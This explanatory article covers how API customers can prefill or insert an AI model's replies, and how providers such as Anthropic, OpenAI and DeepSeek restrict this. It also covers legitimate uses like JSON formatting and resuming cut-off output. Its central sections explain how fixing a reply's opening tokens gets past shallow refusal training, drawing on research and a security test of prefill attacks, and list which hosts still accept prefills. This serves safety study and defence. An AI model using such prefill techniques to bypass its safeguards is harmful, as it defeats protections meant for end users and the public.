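# Letting API customers prefill or edit an AI model's replies: how providers decide

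## How a customer can write part of the model's reply

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run large language models and sell access to them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer is usually a developer who builds a product on the model, such as a tutoring app or a coding tool, for other people, called end users. Each request contains a conversation, which can include messages in the model's name, called assistant turns. The developer's program assembles the request, so the developer can write those messages too. The developer can supply the first words of a reply and let the model finish it, which is called prefilling, or insert an earlier reply that the model never gave.

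Developers have ordinary reasons to write part of a model's reply, such as getting an answer in a fixed format. Providers, the companies that run the models, train them to refuse harmful requests, but in many models the refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the reply. If a customer writes those words, the model often answers the harmful request. Each provider therefore has to decide how much text customers may write as the model, and where.

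### From a list of messages to one sequence

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reply of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred of these steps, and each step continues from the existing text, regardless of who wrote it.

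Chat models use this same process. The developer sends a list of messages, each with some content and a role (user, assistant, or system, which holds standing instructions). Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used open-source library for running models, explains how a template joins the messages into one sequence and inserts control tokens, which mark where each message starts and whose it is. Templates can differ even between models with the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, for example, use different control tokens, and either would perform far worse with the other's. After the last user message, the template usually adds a marker that opens an assistant turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead, since that is also a plausible way for the text to continue.

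Anthropic's Text Completions API, now deprecated, took a single string in which the developer typed the labels for the human and the assistant by hand. The developer could prefill a reply by typing a few more words after the last assistant label. In the newer Messages API, the developer gets the same result by making the last item in the list of messages an assistant message, according to the section of Anthropic's migration guide titled "Putting words in Claude's mouth". In the guide's example, the user writes "Hello", the developer opens the reply with "Hello, my name is", and the API returns only the rest of the reply, starting with "Claude".

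In the common design, the API does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the interface stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full history every time. A user's tenth question is sent with the nine earlier questions and their answers, all taken from the developer's own records. Anthropic tells developers that those earlier answers need not have come from Claude, and calls the ones that did not "synthetic assistant messages". OpenAI's guide to conversation state likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". In its API reference, OpenAI writes that assistant messages "are presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions", which describes how the model treats them and involves no check on where they came from.

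Both companies can also store the conversation history for the developer. OpenAI's Conversations API stores a conversation under its own ID, and a developer can instead refer to a previous response by its ID. Anthropic's message threads, a beta feature, store a conversation that expires five minutes after the last request. Storage gives the provider a record of what its model wrote, but it does not by itself prove that the model wrote every assistant message, because a developer can start a stored OpenAI conversation with their own messages, including ones in the assistant role.

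The model cannot assume that it wrote its earlier turns. A forged turn carries the same markers as a genuine one, so the model has only the wording to go by. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models notice inserted text. They generated 1,527 low-stakes questions with two possible answers, kept those on which a model gave the same answer across seven rephrasings, and then inserted text in the model's name that argued for the other answer. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its messages. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was placed, and never flagged an unaltered conversation. Under the strongest prompting tested, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning. In many cases where it did not identify the text as foreign, it still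 returned to its usual preference. Models can plainly detect some inserted text, but this ability varies so much with the position of the text and the way the question is asked that a provider could hardly rely on it to block forged turns.

### Three kinds of access

A **prefill** is an unfinished assistant turn at the end of the list. The template omits the marker that would close the turn, so the model's next token continues the developer's sentence. Anthropic gives an example, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant". The developer starts the reply with "The answer is (" and limits the output to one token, and the model supplies the letter C. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a developer's published report on testing a new model), Anthropic calls this technique partial-turn prefill and says it is not generally available to outside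 users from Claude Opus 4.6 onward.

An **inserted turn** is a complete earlier assistant message that the developer wrote or altered. The template closes it as usual, a new user message follows, and the model begins a fresh reply. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to choose between indie games and blockbusters and picked indie games. The researchers then inserted a reply that chose blockbusters and asked for one final answer, and the model picked indie games again. Anthropic calls this full-turn prefill and regards partial-turn prefill as more powerful. The small but important difference is that after an inserted turn, the model still picks the first word of its next reply.

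**Edited reasoning** is text that a developer writes or changes in the separate block where many recent models reason before the visible answer. This lets the developer steer the answer before any of it appears. In Hugging Face's example, the user asks for an explanation of 1+1, the developer starts the reasoning with "The user wants a simple addition", and the model continues reasoning from there. Prefilling the visible answer on such models closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model cannot continue inside it. Commercial providers make access to the reasoning harder to get. OpenAI's Responses API, for instance, returns reasoning in encrypted form by default, for the developer to send back with the next request. For closed models that did not accept a prefill in the reasoning itself, Wang and colleagues had to open an imitation reasoning block inside the visible reply.

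### What fixing the first tokens does to the odds

Write x for everything that comes before the reply, and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the reply. Because the model produces one token at a time, the probability of the whole reply is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A prefill of k tokens sets the first k factors to 1. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) explains that the forced tokens become part of the condition and that free generation starts at the next position. The remaining factors are exactly the same as if the model had written that opening itself.

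An example with invented numbers shows what follows for refusals. Suppose that a model, faced with a harmful request, turns to a refusal at the first token with probability 0.95. If it has not refused by then, it does so at the second token with probability 0.40, at the third with probability 0.20, and somewhere in the whole of the remaining reply with probability 0.05. Suppose also that a refusal holds once it has begun. A harmful answer then has to get past all four points. About 97% of this model's refusals occur at the very first token. The developer now fixes some opening tokens, using words that do not refuse:

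| Opening tokens fixed by the developer | Factors that remain | Chance of a harmful answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 | 2.3% |
| First | 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 | 45.6% |
| First two | 0.80 × 0.95 | 76% |
| First three | 0.95 | 95% |

The model is the same in every row. Ordinary testing measures only the top row, which is a poor guide to the others. Suppose a second model differs only in that, if it gets past the third token without refusing, it still switches to a refusal with probability 0.95. In the ordinary test, this model gives a harmful answer about 0.1% of the time, roughly two percentage points less than the first model. With the first three tokens fixed, the second model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time and the first model 95%.

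### Shallow refusals

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real models resemble the first of these imaginary ones. They called the pattern "shallow safety alignment", meaning that safety training changes the underlying model's behaviour mainly over the first few output tokens, enough to produce a basic refusal and little more.

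Their most direct evidence comes from comparing two versions of the same model token by token. The base model has learned to predict text but has had no safety training, and the aligned model is the base model with that training added. Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and produced a harmful answer to each with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. At each position in these answers, they measured how much the two versions' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the aligned model gives token v the probability p(v) and the base model gives it q(v), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v)), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after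 that, which means that a few words into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues did the reverse, giving base models the opening words of a refusal and letting them continue. GPT-4 judged whether the results were harmful. Without a prefilled refusal, the Llama-2-7B base model produced harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions. That rate fell to 16.4% with "I cannot", 5.4% with "I cannot fulfill", and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Gemma-7B fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%, depending on the phrase. These models had no refusal training, but they had learned from ordinary text that a sentence which starts by declining tends to go on declining. That was nearly enough to make them look safe, as the aligned versions produced harmful output for 0% and 2.1% of the instructions without a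 prefilled refusal.

Training can therefore reduce measured harm almost to zero by making a few stock openings very likely, without changing how the model continues after them. The aligned models' replies to the benchmark fit this account. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable". The experiment with refusal openings shows only that training can work this way, but the token-by-token comparison suggests that it did in these models.

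Why would training settle there? Qi and colleagues point to the examples it learns from. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates replies by human writers, and people do not naturally write a reply that starts to help with something harmful and then refuses halfway. In reinforcement learning the model earns its reward on replies it generated itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it collects almost no penalty for what it would do after one. (The remedy they propose is to add the missing examples.)

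In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a further reason for this shallowness. Training changes a model's parameters in proportion to how much a different prediction would have helped, so it changes them very little where the base model already predicts the next token of a refusal with near certainty. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient at that position is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). They also measured these probabilities on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token climbed steeply over the first positions and then levelled off at around one half, in refusals and harmful answers alike. At one half, the bound is too loose to show that the gradient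 is small, and Lyu and colleagues accept that the data match their assumption only in a softened form. The mechanism seems likely to be right in outline, but we cannot tell from the theorem how much of the shallowness it accounts for.

The weakness can also be exploited without prefilling. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Claude's prefill interface exposed it directly, but that some attacks exploit it from the user's side by searching for text that makes an agreeable opening more likely. When they fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, six steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed most. In the 2025 conference version, they add that shallowness does not explain every vulnerability. Both models in their central comparison have about seven billion parameters and are now old.

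### What happens inside the model

All of this describes behaviour, and leaves open whether a prefilled model no longer represents the request as harmful, or still does and answers anyway. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) examined the internal activations of four small open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) and firmly concluded that they still represented the request as harmful when they answered.

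Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state at the last token of the request and outputs a harm score. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the four models, a short affirmative prefill cut refusals on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests it then answered had an average harm score of 0.975. Harmful requests averaged 0.966 without a prefill, when the model refused them, and benign requests averaged 0.055. Across the four models, the harmful requests answered after a prefill scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Kwon points out that part of this result is true by construction, because these models process text from left to right, so text placed after the request cannot change the state computed at the request. The result does show that the harm scores were high to begin with, and that low scores do not explain which requests the model answers under a full-strength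 prefill.

The failure therefore has to lie in the reply. To find where, Kwon took the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from benign requests and added it back at different positions in the prefilled reply:

- Over the first half of the reply, refusals came back in 42% of cases, as many as when Kwon treated the whole reply (41%).
- Over the second half they came back in only 6%, even at double strength.
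- At the single token where the model starts writing, the figure was 9%.

So the decision to refuse depends on a stretch of early tokens, somewhat longer than the one or two words that "shallow refusal" might suggest. The intervention is imprecise. In a closely related test, adding the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, but adding a random direction of equal size still restored 14%. Kwon got better results with a more precise version, which transplanted the difference between the model's refusing and complying states into the early part of the reply. This restored refusals in 74% of held-out cases, while a random substitute restored none.

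A prefill might suppress a safety mechanism, or it might just give the model a text to continue. Kwon tested this by blocking the early part of the reply from attending to the prefilled words. In the safety-trained model, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% in a control that blocked an equal amount of attention to other text. Kwon repeated the test on the model's base version, which has no refusal training to suppress. Harmful content fell there too, from 64% to 25%, and stayed at 64% in the control. A prefill therefore seems to work mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began, which also made Qi's base models look safe when their replies started with an apology. Kwon did find a small tendency to refuse that only the safety-trained model has.

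Yang and colleagues tracked the signals through the prefill, where they can change. In their open-weight models, both the harm signal and the refusal signal weakened as the prefill grew longer. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of benign requests, while the harm signal was still detectable. This agrees with Kwon's account, but one of Kwon's own controls gives reason for caution. An unrelated, harmless opening lowered a similar measurement even more than the attack did, so a measurement taken on prefilled words partly reflects the words themselves.

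Kwon's main experiments on the mechanism used two models with fewer than four billion parameters. The basic pattern (a strong harm reading alongside a collapse in refusals) also appeared at 7 and 14 billion, and the base-model result held at 7 billion, but the pattern may not carry over unchanged to the largest commercial systems, which have had much heavier safety training. Whatever the model's size, a separate classifier that reads only the user's request receives the same text whether or not the developer has prefilled the reply, so a prefill cannot disable it. Such a classifier could still miss harmful requests that are phrased in unfamiliar ways. Harmful requests scored an average of 0.97 on Kwon's probe when their phrasing resembled its training data, and 0.49 when it did not.

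## What each provider accepts

As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets ordinary customers prefill replies from its newest models. Anthropic's API returns an error. OpenAI's API treats the prefilled text as a finished message, and the model starts a new one. Both companies still accept complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation. DeepSeek and Mistral offer prefill as a feature, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its replies.

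| Provider and models | Prefill | Inserted turns | Edited reasoning | Request that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Accepted, but not with extended thinking | Accepted | Not accepted in the latest assistant message | 400 error |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview, and models from Claude 4.6 to Opus 5 | Not accepted | Accepted | Not accepted in the latest assistant message | 400 error |
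| Anthropic: Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Not accepted | Accepted, but new accounts cannot change the text before reasoning that they send back | Not accepted | 400 error, or the API drops the affected reasoning if the developer asks for that |
| Anthropic: Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Not accepted | As in the row above, for every account | Not accepted | As in the row above |
| OpenAI | Not continued; the model starts a new message | Accepted | Encrypted by default | No error for a final assistant message |
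| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accepted in a 2026 test | Accepted in the same test | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | Accepted if the message carries a "prefix" flag | Accepted, without the flag | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amazon Bedrock: DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | Not accepted | Unclear | Unclear | 400 error |
| Open-weight models on the operator's own server | Accepted; some server software does not continue the text | Accepted | Accepted | No rule unless the operator adds one |

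A 400 error is the standard web response to an invalid request. The server sends it without passing the text to the model.

### How Anthropic withdrew prefill

Anthropic used to encourage prefill. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, whose sample code used a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from June 2024, called prefill a "powerful technique". In a later version, Anthropic noted that prefill did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which a Claude model reasons before it answers, and that a prefill ending in a space caused an error.

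The company then removed the feature one model at a time. The main dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its list of models that it has retired or plans to retire:

- **5 February 2026:** Claude Opus 4.6 launches without prefill.
- **17 February:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 launches, also without it.
- **7 April:** Anthropic gives invited organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which rejects prefills too.
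- **9 June:** Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launch with the same restriction.
- **1 September:** Claude Fable 5.1 launches. For new accounts, the API now also checks whether the developer has changed the conversation that led up to a stored piece of reasoning.
- **7 October:** Claude Haiku 5.5 brings both restrictions to the line that Anthropic sells for high-volume work.
- **9 November:** Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launch, with the history check for every account.
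- **30 November:** Anthropic retires Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the platforms that Anthropic runs, only Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still accept a prefill.
- **22 January 2027:** Opus 4.5 is due to retire, which will leave Haiku 4.5.

Developers seem to have had no advance notice that new models would reject prefills. Anthropic's page introducing Claude 4.6 listed deprecations separately from breaking changes. The deprecations included fixed thinking budgets and an old output format parameter, which still worked but would be removed in a later model. Prefill was among the breaking changes and failed from the first day. A couple of weeks after the launch, ProAndMax complained in a blog post, *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, that there was "no deprecation period, just gone". Anthropic's current list of deprecated API parameters includes temperature and two related settings,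 but not prefill.

The complaint is fair for anyone who wanted the new model immediately, but developers who stayed on an older model were not affected that day. Sonnet 4.5 accepted prefills for almost ten months after Opus 4.6 launched, which gave developers time to rewrite theirs, although in February they had no retirement date to plan around. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and it gave 61 days for Sonnet 4.5.

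Anthropic says in *Prompting best practices* that it dropped prefill because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. Prefill's old conflict with extended thinking may also have mattered. Developers cannot turn thinking off on the Fable models and Opus 5.5, so prefill in its earlier form would not have worked on them. But this conflict cannot be the whole explanation, because thinking was still optional on several of the first models to lose prefill.

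The error message for a prefilled request includes the sentence "The conversation must end with a user message". The check covers only the role of the last message, so it also rejects requests that end with an assistant message by accident. In a forum post titled *Bug: All Claude models fail with HTTP 400*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity described sessions with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 that ran normally for a while, then stopped with this error after using 130 credits. The user suspected that the tool had started putting an assistant message last when it assembled the history.

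### What Claude developers can still change

Anthropic's ban on prefill applies only to the last message. Developers may still add replies that the model never gave, as long as a user message follows them.

The rules for reasoning are stricter. Recent Claude models return their reasoning in encrypted thinking blocks, which the developer sends back with the next request. If a developer edits, reorders or removes these blocks in the latest assistant message, Anthropic's API returns a 400 error.

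The check introduced in September also covers the text around the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API verifies that each reasoning block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. Anthropic introduced the check mainly to stop other companies from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. It applies to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A mismatch causes an error by default, but the developer can tell the API to drop the affected blocks instead. The model then answers without that part of its earlier reasoning.

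The effect of inserting or changing a turn therefore depends on where it is in the conversation. Suppose a conversation has five exchanges and the model reasoned in each. If the developer rewrites the second reply, the thinking blocks in the third, fourth and fifth no longer match their history. With the drop setting, the request still goes through, but the model loses those three blocks. If the developer instead adds a turn at the end, all of Claude's earlier reasoning stays valid. Anthropic lets developers append a turn from another provider's model this way, as ordinary text, and they could presumably append an invented reply too.

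For some mismatches, the API leaves out the thinking blocks instead of returning an error. Opus 5.5 cannot use thinking blocks from Fable 5.1, for example, so the API drops them when a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5. It also drops blocks from certain models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, when they come from an unrelated account. A developer who never inspects the response could miss that the model is working without the earlier reasoning.

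### OpenAI treats the last message as history

OpenAI's guide to conversation state presents assistant messages as a record of earlier turns and describes no way to continue an unfinished one. Developers who have tried report that the API accepts a final assistant message, but the model then starts a new one. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, a developer ended a request to GPT-4o with a single "<", expecting the model to continue from there, but it began its own message with another "<". Someone replied that developers can supply assistant messages only as history, because the API always adds a hidden opening for the next message, as chat templates do. A reply in another thread, *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, gives the same explanation and adds that some models pick up roughly where the text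 stopped, while others repeat it. In *Continuation of model response with hardcoded previous session*, a developer sent GPT-5 half a sentence about where monkeys live, and the model did not return the rest.

The variation helps explain why some people believe that prefill works on OpenAI's models. In *fix bug when resuming generation with OpenAI models*, RaoulDrake proposed a change to Guidance, an open-source library for controlling model output, and reported that OpenAI's models could then complete a partial response. One of the library's maintainers answered that OpenAI's API does not allow it. Both could be right about what they saw, because a model that reads half a sentence in its history may well finish it in a new message, even though the developer has not chosen that message's first words.

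Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, reached a different conclusion in *Sockpuppeting* (2026), which compares how several hosts handle prefill and tests eleven models with it. The paper lists OpenAI's own API as blocking prefill, based on a reply in the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* that Do attributes to an OpenAI engineer. According to the reply, OpenAI has no plans to allow prefill because it gets around some of the safety training. This establishes OpenAI's policy at the time, but a company can refuse to continue a message without rejecting the request, and the developers' reports suggest that OpenAI does this.

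Do's tests of OpenAI models went through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the API accepted the supplied text. In one published example, the model appears not to have continued it. The supplied text opened a JSON object and began the value of its first field, but instead of completing that value, GPT-4o produced a whole new object with a different field name. If Azure handled the other requests the same way, Do's results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini measure the effect of inserted turns rather than of prefill.

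The developers' reports cover models up to GPT-5. OpenAI's current guide, whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, gives no sign of a change. It also tells developers who send back encrypted reasoning to preserve the history that produced it, because editing that history affects the reasoning.

### Google, DeepSeek and Mistral

The best evidence for Google is Do's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running models. The API accepted requests that ended with an assistant message, including some that also contained an invented earlier reply. Do concludes that the model continued the supplied text, but the published examples would look much the same if it had begun a new turn. Results from a model this old are also weak evidence of how Google's current models behave.

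Developers using DeepSeek or Mistral mark a reply to be continued by adding the setting "prefix": true to the last assistant message, according to LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, the manual of a library that translates requests between providers' formats. In its example, the user asks who won the World Cup in 2022, the developer supplies the word "Argentina", and a DeepSeek model continues from there. The flag distinguishes an opening to be continued from a complete answer, which a server has to treat alike if it receives no flag. LiteLLM also lists Anthropic as supporting the feature, but only its older models still do.

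### Why one model behaves differently through different hosts

A request may pass through a developer's framework, a routing service and the host's server before it reaches the model. Each of these can reject the list of messages, rewrite it or pass it on unchanged, so whether a prefill works depends on them as well as on the model.

Llama-3.1-8B accepts a prefill when self-hosted, but on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from many developers, Do received a 400 error because the last turn was not a user message. DeepSeek-R1 also rejected prefills on Bedrock, although DeepSeek offers the feature through its own API. But developers used prefill on Bedrock with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got the error when they switched to Sonnet 4.6, so Do's summary of Bedrock as a host that blocks prefill is too broad. In Do's test, Google's Vertex AI accepted prefills for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude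 4 Sonnet but rejected them for Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's own error message.

Newer Claude models do not accept prefills on any of the large clouds. Anthropic's retirement dates for models apply only to the platforms it operates itself. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud set their own dates, so an older model that accepts prefills may remain available there after Anthropic has retired it from its own API.

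Each host also defines an account differently, which complicates the history check. On Anthropic's API an account is an organisation, on Bedrock it is an AWS account, and on the Google-managed service it is a single project. With Fable 5.1, a company that opened its Anthropic account in 2024 could edit the history before a thinking block on Anthropic's API. If the company set up a new Google Cloud project in October 2026, the same edit would fail there by default.

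Routing services make this harder to predict. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to whichever host can serve them, warns that the history check on Fable 5.1 depends on the host. Some hosts already return the error, and the others may start to. OpenRouter passes the error on and removes the mismatched blocks only if the developer asks.

Other layers hide the rule from developers. When a conversation for a newer Claude model ends with an assistant message, Agno, a framework for building AI agents, now adds a user message after it, so the developer's opening becomes an earlier turn in the conversation (*Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, 2026). ProAndMax's tool instead turns the opening into an instruction in the system prompt, which the model can ignore. The requests succeed in both cases, but neither tool prefills the reply. A developer who sees no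 error could easily believe that prefill still works.

Some hosts of open-weight models do not continue a final assistant message either. A thread on the suggestions page of Nebius, a hosting company, is titled *if last api message is assistant it should be continued*. One commenter proposed that developers add a message asking the model to continue exactly where it left off, but conceded that several models would need examples to do this.

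### Models on the operator's own server

Anthropic enforces its rule with a check in its server software. A model's parameters contain no such check, and operators who run a model from published parameters can choose their own server software. According to Do, three common choices, Ollama, vLLM and TGI, do not restrict the order of messages by default.

These programs differ in how they handle a final assistant message after accepting it. *Prefilling assistant message in openai compatible API* (matteoserva, 2025) describes an extension to llama.cpp, another popular program, that lets developers prefill either the answer or the model's reasoning. The project adopted it on 29 April 2025. In the discussion, matteoserva considered several ways for developers to request prefill, including a flag on the message, as in LiteLLM, and a setting for the whole request, which vLLM calls continue_final_message.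 Another proposal was a startup option to let the operator turn prefill off. By contrast, in *Feature Request*, fonfonya asked for prefill in the OpenVINO model server because the server closed the final assistant message as a finished turn.

An operator can get around a limitation like OpenVINO's by changing the software, or by writing the token sequence directly instead of sending a list of messages. An operator can also add a restriction, and Do recommends that companies that host their own models reject any request whose last message has the assistant role. This would stop a company's customers from prefilling through its service, but anyone else can download the same parameters and run them on a server without the check.

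## The case for letting developers start the reply

Developers who write the start of a reply know exactly how it will begin, because the opening is in place before the model produces anything. They can instead ask in the system prompt for an answer with no introduction, and the model will usually comply, but Anthropic warns that such an instruction does not guarantee how the response starts. A program that processes thousands of replies overnight may fail on a stray "Here you go" that someone reading a chat window would hardly notice.

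Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, an early guide whose sample code used Claude 2.1, described prefilling as unique to Claude. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, called it "one of Claude's most interesting features".

### JSON and other fixed formats

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data. A JSON object is a list of named values between curly brackets. In Anthropic's standard example, the user gives Claude a short advertisement for the SmartHome Mini, a home assistant that is 5 inches wide and costs $49.99 in black or white. The user asks Claude to extract the name, size, price and color as a JSON object.

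In Anthropic's example without a prefill, Claude got the data right but opened with an introductory sentence, put the JSON object in a code block, repeated the details as a list and offered further help. A program that parses the whole reply as JSON gets an error at the first word.

To prevent this, the developer ends the request with an assistant message that contains one character, an opening curly bracket. Claude's reply then consists of the rest of the object:

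```
"name": "SmartHome Mini",
"size": "5 inches wide",
"price": "$49.99",
"colors": ["black", "white"]
}
```

Prefilling the reply with an opening bracket works because the model is then very likely to write a field name in quotation marks next, and very unlikely to write a friendly introduction. The developer's program has to add the bracket back before it reads the object.

In its early guide, Anthropic wrote that the bracket constrains the output to the rest of the requested JSON, which overstates what one character can do. The requested field was "color", but Claude named it "colors" and put a list in it, so a program looking for "color" would find nothing. A longer prefill constrains the output a little more. The prefill that ProAndMax could no longer use when Anthropic released Claude 4.6 also included the first field's name and the opening quotation mark of its value, so the model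 only had to supply the value. It would still not have constrained any later fields.

A prefill also doesn't determine how the reply ends, so developers add a stop sequence, a string that makes the API stop generating when the model produces it. MemberJunction's *Assistant Prefill & Stop Sequences Guide*, written for users of a software framework, recommends starting the reply with the marker that opens a JSON code block and stopping at the marker that closes it. The reply then contains only JSON. The same method produces a database query without commentary.

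If the provider does not support prefill, the model may write an introduction and open its own code block, which can trigger the stop sequence before the reply contains any data. Thought Eddies' *Prefill And Stop Sequences*, a 2024 developer's note, describes XML, another data format, as a better fit than JSON for use with stop sequences because it ends less ambiguously. An XML closing tag names the element it closes, but the first closing bracket in a JSON reply may only end a smaller object inside the main one.

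### Introductions, labels and characters

The same method removes introductions from ordinary prose. Anthropic lists one such prefill, "Here is the requested summary:" followed by a line break. Because the prefill already contains the introduction, the model starts with the summary itself, and the end user sees only the summary.

When the model has to choose among fixed labels, the developer ends the prefilled text just before the label, as in the question about the Latin for "ant". The answer can then be a single token, which makes this a cheap way to sort a large number of support emails, for example. The model can still produce a label that is not on the list, although the listed ones are far more likely. It also has to choose without reasoning first, which hardly matters for sorting emails but could matter on a hard question.

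In role-play, the prefill is the character's name in square brackets. In Anthropic's example, Claude plays Sherlock Holmes, and after fifty turns the user sends a photo of a muddy shoe and asks what Holmes deduces about its owner. Without a prefill, Claude's answer starts "As an AI assistant". With the prefill "[Sherlock Holmes]", Claude addresses Watson and deduces from the mud and the knots in the laces that the owner is a doctor. A name in brackets looks like the start of a line in a play, and that character's speech normally follows. Anthropic labels the successful version as using role prompting, so a description of the character in the system prompt may also have helped.

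### Resuming a reply that stopped too early

Every model has a maximum length for a single reply, and a long answer can be cut off in the middle of a line. The developer can then send the unfinished reply back as a prefill, and the model continues from the last character.

Users of aider, a programming assistant that runs in a terminal, asked for prefilling in June 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could produce at most 4,096 tokens per reply in aider. In *Sonnet 3.5 is using a lot of output tokens*, vessenes (2024) reported that a large change to a program had hit this limit. Another user, Emasoft, reached it every three or four exchanges. In one case, a function accepted two arguments but needed four, so the model had to rewrite every line that called it, which took more than 4,000 tokens.

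Aider's maintainer, paul-gauthier, first tried to make Sonnet write less. Sonnet described each edit as a block of existing code followed by its replacement, and when it had to change two lines that were far apart, it also copied out everything between them. The maintainer told it more firmly to keep the blocks short, but users kept hitting the output limit. A user called cngarrison then suggested sending the partial reply back as the last assistant message, which had already worked for them on XML much longer than the limit. Aider adopted the idea within days. When cngarrison tried it on a large job, all but one of the edits applied cleanly, and the model had to redo that one. Emasoft called the feature "truly the holy grail" and planned to cancel subscriptions to two competing tools. Aider now documents it as "infinite output", for models that support prefill.

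These comments come from a handful of enthusiastic users, and nobody in the thread measured how often the joined text was wrong. But exact continuation matters in code, for example, because a repeated half-line can make an edit unusable. The developer who started the OpenAI forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message* tried the obvious alternative, a new user message that says "Continue", and found it inconsistent because the model would start again from the beginning. Output limits have risen a lot since 2024, so fewer replies run into them, but a dropped connection can still interrupt a reply of any length.

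Developers may also stop a reply on purpose. The same forum user wanted to watch the text as it arrived, stop the model whenever it wrote "Chat", add "GPT" and let it continue as if it had written "ChatGPT" itself. With matteoserva's llama.cpp extension, an operator can limit reasoning time by stopping the reasoning, marking it as finished and letting the model continue to its answer.

### What agents and editing tools need

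An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results as it goes. Each step usually means another request with the whole history in it, and developers have good reasons to change that history along the way. Most of these changes do not require a prefill:

| Task | What the developer sends | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a saved session | The stored conversation and a new user message | Inserted turns |
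| Summarise old turns to save space | A short summary in place of many messages | Inserted turns, or neither if a user message holds the summary |
| Inject a reminder | A standing rule, repeated late in the conversation | Neither; a user or system message can hold it |
| Correct a finished step | The earlier reply without the mistake | Inserted turns |
| Correct a step in progress | The unfinished reply with its last words changed | Prefill |
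| Show examples | Invented questions with model answers | Inserted turns |
| Move to another model | The previous model's replies | Inserted turns |

A provider that doesn't store conversations itself must accept assistant messages from developers' records so that users can ask follow-up questions. The basic design of these APIs therefore gives developers some access to earlier turns.

Aider combines several of these tasks in one request. According to OpenOxide's *Token Budgeting*, a third-party description of aider's code, it puts example conversations right after the system prompt. It then adds reference files, an outline of the project's code, the chat history, the files that the user is editing and the new message, and ends with a reminder of its instructions. The chat history may be a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In the Claude app, Claude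 also summarises earlier messages for many paying users when a conversation approaches the limit, according to Anthropic's *Understand Claude error messages*.

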